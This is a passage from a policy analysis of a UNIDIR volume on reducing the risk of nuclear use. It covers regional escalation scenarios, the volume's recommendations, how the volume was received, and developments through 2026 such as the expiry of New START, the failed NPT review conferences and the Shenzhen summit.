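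Ogilvie-White considers escalation more likely. In her scenario, a skirmish in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas grows, the United States and South Korea detect North Korean missiles on the move, and the United States launches a nuclear strike. North Korea might have moved the missiles only to protect them. North Korea's shelling of the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong in November 2010 is a partial precedent. South Korea responded with restraint, but a future president might feel unable to. The American commands that plan conventional and nuclear war work separately, and Ogilvie-White wants them to study escalation together. She also wants both sides to keep open the hotline that the Korean leaders set up in 2018.

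The unauthorized scenario begins with the collapse of Kim Jong Un's government. Rival factions gain access to the weapons, several countries send in troops without coordinating, and fighting between them escalates to nuclear use. Ogilvie-White suggests that the P5 work with South Korea and Japan to plan for a collapse, which they could do without North Korea's consent. Kim would probably see such planning as preparation to remove him, a drawback she does not discuss.

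In the accidental scenario, a North Korean missile fails while flying over Japan and crashes in a populated area, and the resulting crisis escalates to nuclear use. In April 2017, a Hwasong-12 missile failed about a minute after launch and hit a North Korean city. Four months later, North Korea fired the same type of missile over Japan. Giving notice of tests and choosing flight paths that avoid Japan would reduce this risk. Ogilvie-White also hopes that China could persuade Kim to accept advice on safety, because he closed his nuclear test site in 2018 after Chinese geologists warned that it might collapse.

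The collapse and the missile crash both end with governments using nuclear weapons in a conflict, which Wan's definitions would class as escalatory use. In both scenarios, the pathway's name describes the trigger, and the last chance to prevent nuclear use is to manage the crisis that follows. That requires contact with North Korea, which may make its arsenal seem legitimate. Ogilvie-White thinks it is virtually impossible to reduce the risk without some harm to non-proliferation.

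### Europe, Southern Asia and the Middle East

Ulrich Kühn believes that Russia and NATO are preparing for the wrong dangers because both concentrate on extreme scenarios, such as a Russian seizure of Baltic territory backed by nuclear strikes, and pay too little attention to how plausible they are. He partly blames "risk entrepreneurs", analysts close to governments who exaggerate threats and recommend military responses. He also points out that Russia had not used NATO's internal quarrels to occupy Baltic territory. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 weakens this argument, though Ukraine was not a NATO member. His distinctive proposal is to set up two risk reduction centres, one for the Baltic and one for the Black Sea, where liaison officers would exchange military data and help contain accidents.

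Manpreet Sethi describes Southern Asia as a nuclear chain. China arms itself with the United States in mind, India responds to China, and Pakistan responds to India. An agreement between any two of them therefore leaves out a cause of their rivalry. The three Asian states also disagree about how dangerous the situation is, and Pakistan uses the fear of nuclear war to deter a conventional attack by India. Sethi proposes that China and India turn their separate no-first-use pledges into a treaty. The treaty would require little change from them, since their doctrines already agree, but it would not bind Pakistan. China also refuses nuclear talks with India, because it does not want to recognise India's arsenal as legitimate.

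The Middle East has one nuclear-armed state, Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having the weapons. Hassan Elbahtimy thinks this policy may slow escalation, because Israel could reveal its arsenal as a warning before using it. But the secrecy may make accidents and misunderstandings more likely. During the 1973 war, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan suggested that Israel consider the nuclear option, but Prime Minister Golda Meir showed no interest. Regional talks in the 1990s failed because Arab states wanted Israel to disarm, while Israel wanted only to manage the existing situation. Elbahtimy therefore recommends a "backdoor" approach, in which states build confidence on general security matters without putting nuclear weapons on the agenda.

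### Common causes and recommendations

In the concluding chapter of the UNIDIR volume, Wan finds four sources of risk that recur across the regions: competition among major powers, the spread of that rivalry into regional disputes, distrust among nuclear-armed states, and the security dilemma. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive preparations make another feel less safe, so it arms in turn. The four sources reinforce each other, and no region can remove them alone.

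Wan first recommends more dialogue on strategy, above all between the United States and Russia and between the United States and China. He puts this first because he considers more ambitious measures unfeasible until there is more trust. Sethi points out that talks don't require any state to limit its weapons, but this also means a government can talk for years without changing anything.

He next asks states to preserve and extend restraint. They could keep existing treaties or put informal practices into writing. China, India and Pakistan, for example, could formalize the low alert levels of their forces. Wan also supports rules against cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications, though he concedes that they would be more symbolic than verifiable.

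The third recommendation is better use of notifications and crisis channels. During the Syrian war, American and Russian officers used a dedicated line to keep their forces apart. Elbahtimy writes that it ended in 2017 after a dispute over American strikes, but according to the October 2017 article he cites, it was being used 15 to 20 times a day. The line evidently survived the dispute or resumed after it. Wan warns that too much information can confuse leaders in a crisis, so a channel should carry what they need to interpret an event.

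Wan's last recommendation is a political commitment to reduce nuclear risk, supported by summits, public education and better analysis. He takes up Kühn's proposal to involve a wider range of experts, including historians and regional specialists, in judging which scenarios are realistic. These experts would need access to government planning, which is difficult given the secrecy Wan describes throughout the volume.

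## How was the report received, and have states acted on it?

Wan addressed the recommendations to governments, but the volume's visible users were mostly other specialists. The evidence of its use consists of only a few citations and some follow-up papers, several of them by people who had already worked with UNIDIR. Diplomatic interest in risk reduction grew over the same years, but it had begun before the volume was published in April 2020, so its growth is weak evidence of the volume's influence.

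### Who used the volume

Messmer (2020) made early use of two of the volume's chapters in *Strategic Risk Reduction in the European Context*, a June report for BASIC, a London research group. She draws on Panda to describe how misperception could lead Russia and NATO into an escalation neither intended, and cites Kühn on how a hostile political climate gives worst-case analysis more attention than it deserves. The Dutch foreign ministry funded the project, which involved around 70 experts, and the Dutch government's official publications site carries her report, so two of the volume's arguments reached a government at second hand. Messmer uses a 2019 list of causes (mistrust, ambiguity, escalation and arms racing) rather than the volume's four pathways.

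Stefanovich, who works at a Moscow research institute, cites the volume in *Great Power Risk Reduction Measures and Lessons for the Asia-Pacific* (2022) as his example of the "substantial research" on the subject, then turns to practical measures. He makes more use of a short brief that Panda wrote for UNIDIR than of the volume, citing the brief on the effects of American missile defences.

Wan's framework seems to have spread independently of the volume. In *The Risk of Nuclear Conflict*, Caughley (2023) sorts the danger into the same four types but cites Wan's 2019 paper rather than the volume. Caughley was not an outsider, since he had edited UNIDIR's 2017 study with Wan and Borrie. He also changes the framework by defining risk as probability multiplied by severity, whereas Wan considers only the likelihood of use. Wan also presented the pathways at an online Harvard seminar. The Belfer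 Center's announcement, *Nuclear Weapon Risk Reduction*, mentions the framework but not the volume.

### UNIDIR's later work

UNIDIR turned chapters of the volume into policy briefs. In *Perceptions in the Euro-Atlantic* (2020), Kühn keeps his chapter's criticism of worst-case analysis and its proposal for centres in the Baltic and Black Sea regions. He uses less of the framework, opening with deliberate use in a crisis, use under a state's doctrine and inadvertent use, without treating unauthorized use separately. He puts more weight on a cycle in which fear changes doctrines and weapons, political restraint weakens, and fear grows again. He also welcomes American and Russian working-group meetings on doctrine and warheads, held in Vienna and Helsinki later in 2020.

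That December Wan, by then a lead researcher at UNIDIR, applied all four pathways to NATO in a paper for an Italian institute. UNIDIR's "Friction Points" series instead examined single problems in more depth. One of its papers, *The Cyber–Nuclear Nexus* (2021), by Wan and two colleagues, covers cyber operations against nuclear forces, which the volume had discussed across several chapters. Wan moved to SIPRI in 2022 to direct its programme on weapons of mass destruction, and his work there on AI is similarly narrow in focus.

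In April 2026 UNIDIR published Sarah Ruth Opatowski's *Nuclear Risk Reduction: An Illustrative Compendium*. It collects proposals that states made between the 2015 NPT review conference and the 2024 preparatory meeting, drawn from more than 100 official documents. Opatowski sorts them by type of measure into eight categories, such as crisis management, transparency and technological governance. Wan's pathways match each measure to a danger, so the compendium is closer to his 2019 catalogue than to the 2020 volume. A diplomat can use the compendium to find out which states support hotlines, for example, but Opatowski, like Wan, does not assess how well the measures would work.

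Her main contribution is evidence of which measures different states favour. The nuclear-weapon states talk more about arms control, while states without nuclear weapons talk more about cutting stockpiles. Among operational measures, the P5 most often mention de-targeting, which means not aiming missiles at any state in peacetime, while states without the weapons more often ask for de-alerting. The P5 have evidently preferred the less demanding measure, since Stefanovich points out that de-targeting is hard to verify and that a state could probably reverse it in minutes.

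### Does risk reduction displace disarmament?

Opatowski names Egypt, Iran and South Africa among the states that fear risk reduction will distract from disarmament or replace it. In 2020, Messmer similarly found that some governments suspected the nuclear-weapon states of talking about risk to avoid talking about disarmament. South Africa has unusual standing to make this complaint because it dismantled its own nuclear weapons and belongs to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans them and took effect in 2021. Austria, another member, and other states criticised the modernisation of arsenals in a 2024 working paper. Opatowski cites it for the view that modernisation increases the risk and goes back on existing commitments.

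Governments that rely on deterrence start from the opposite premise, that nuclear weapons can help prevent war. In their joint statement of January 2022, the P5 said that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war. In the UNIDIR volume, Wan quotes Ford, the American official who launched the initiative on conditions for disarmament, as saying in March 2019 that maximising regional security and stability is "nuclear risk reduction in the highest sense". This premise is why many of these governments oppose no first use and de-alerting.

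Wan replies that risk reduction can make disarmament talks easier. He adds in the NATO paper that it is no substitute for disarmament, since some risk will remain as long as the weapons do. The two aims are therefore compatible, but the objection is mostly about how governments use their limited time and attention. Events since 2020 give the objectors some support, since the P5 have produced statements about risk while the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons has expired. But work on risk reduction did not crowd out work on the treaty, because the United States and Russia did little of either.

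### Is the danger exaggerated?

Tertrais reached his sceptical view by re-examining the supposed close calls since 1945. He argues that if good management resolved them, they are poor evidence of a permanently high risk. Stefanovich disagrees, citing senior decision-makers who credited luck as much as judgement. Wan also cites a 2014 paper by Borrie for the view that Tertrais's reasoning is an inductive fallacy, because a system can be dangerous for a long time before it fails.

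If the chance of nuclear use had been 1 per cent in each of the 75 years after 1945, the chance of getting through the whole period without any use would still have been about 47 per cent. At 4 per cent a year, it would have been about 5 per cent. The record of non-use is therefore good evidence against a high constant risk, which is the claim Tertrais attacks. But it is consistent with both a tiny risk and a risk of 1 per cent a year, which is a lot for a disaster on this scale.

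### Does hostility make the effort futile?

Some critics think that the collapse of arms control shows a lack of political will, and that risk reduction will fail for the same reason. Wan replies that adversaries can still explain their doctrines and cooperate against accidents and unauthorized use, as they did during the Cold War. In the NATO paper he also cites the alliance's 1967 Harmel Report, which combined military deterrence with a search for more stable relations with the Soviet bloc. A series of East–West negotiations followed.

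These examples show that rivals can cooperate, but most of them date from periods when relations were improving. Wan's list of American–Soviet agreements on preventing accidental war has entries for 1971 and 1972 and then nothing until 1987, a gap that includes the false alarm Petrov dealt with in 1983. The Moscow–Washington hotline supports Wan's case better, because the two governments set it up within a year of the Cuban crisis.

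Events since 2020 also suggest that the objection that risk reduction is futile is too sweeping. In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the American and Russian militaries opened a communication line to avoid accidental clashes. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, its foreign ministry said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. China gave the United States some advance notice when it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, although Japan said it had received none. In May 2025, the heads of military operations of India and Pakistan agreed over their hotline to end four days of fighting.

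Such channels are inexpensive, and both sides can want them out of self-interest, but they work only if someone answers. North Korea stopped answering the inter-Korean hotlines in April 2023, which cut off the contact that Ogilvie-White had wanted to protect.

### New START

Wan ends the volume with a timetable. States were to immediately affirm their commitment to reducing nuclear risk. Over the next 12 to 18 months, they would set up a dedicated forum, extend New START and review their crisis channels. After that, they could consider new agreements with mutual limits, perhaps covering cyberspace and outer space.

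The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in February 2021, before the deadline and two weeks after Joe Biden became president. Both Biden and the Russian government had already favoured an extension, so the report may not have influenced the decision.

The extension gave the two governments five years to negotiate a successor, but they did not produce one. Borrie had valued the treaty's verification system as a means of clarification and contact, but inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, while promising to observe the limits. The treaty ended in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that no agreement limited the two countries' strategic weapons for the first time in decades. They mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while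 the two sides discussed a future agreement.

Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published when the six months were up, reports that Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making more proposals. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

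Russian officials blame the United States. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, says Washington has confirmed that it is ready to use its "return potential", the stored warheads it could put back on missiles. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, relays the charge for Russian state media, and Gatilov is an interested party. The disagreement over China is easier to establish because it is much older. In 2020, Wan and several contributors to the report urged an extension whether or not China joined a later treaty. In 2026, the question of China's participation was an obstacle to even a temporary freeze.

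### The P5 and the review conferences

The P5 set up a working group on risk reduction in December 2021, according to Caughley. The following month their leaders issued a joint statement reaffirming the Reagan–Gorbachev declaration and renewing a pledge from 2000 that none of their weapons are aimed at any state. The statement was close to the high-level commitment Wan had wanted. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and used nuclear threats to deter other countries from intervening, which Caughley calls an abuse of deterrence. The joint statement did not prevent the threats, and it is impossible to tell whether it made nuclear use less likely, since nobody knows what Russia would have done without it.

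The working group also did not meet Wan's request for a wider forum, because it left out the four nuclear-armed states that the NPT does not recognise. The American initiative on conditions for disarmament had a broader membership. It published conclusions in 2024, but Opatowski notes that the participants had not approved them by consensus.

The NPT review conference that UNIDIR had prepared for finally met in August 2022. The P5 submitted a joint paper on strategic risk reduction, and the draft final document had passages on the subject. Russia then blocked the document over wording about nuclear power plants in Ukraine, so those passages never took effect. The 2026 conference also failed, this time over Iran. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Six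 months later, in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

These failures show a weakness in relying on the conferences. Because final documents require consensus, one regional dispute can block a paragraph on missile notifications that nobody opposes. Wan had warned that risk reduction could not be confined to the NPT, though he was concerned about the treaty's membership rather than the consensus rule.

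### Human control of nuclear launch

The United States, Britain and France promised at the 2022 NPT review conference to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia joined neither statement.

The two promises differ in scope. The word "informing" could cover the analysis of warning data, where Borrie and Wan expected AI to be used first. The American–Chinese statement covers only the final decision, so a leader could keep it while relying on a machine's mistaken report of an attack. Both are political declarations with no means of verification.

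### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, according to a Reuters report in the Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that their declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence about nuclear war but asked for "action on disarmament diplomacy".

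Wan thought separate American talks with Russia and with China would suit the three governments better than a three-way forum. The summit suggests that a three-way meeting is possible when limits on weapons are not up for negotiation. An analyst quoted in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026) considers it a success for China that it avoided committing to trilateral nuclear negotiations. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level. Officials at that level would have to decide whether the dialogue covers topics such as doctrine, missile warnings or AI.
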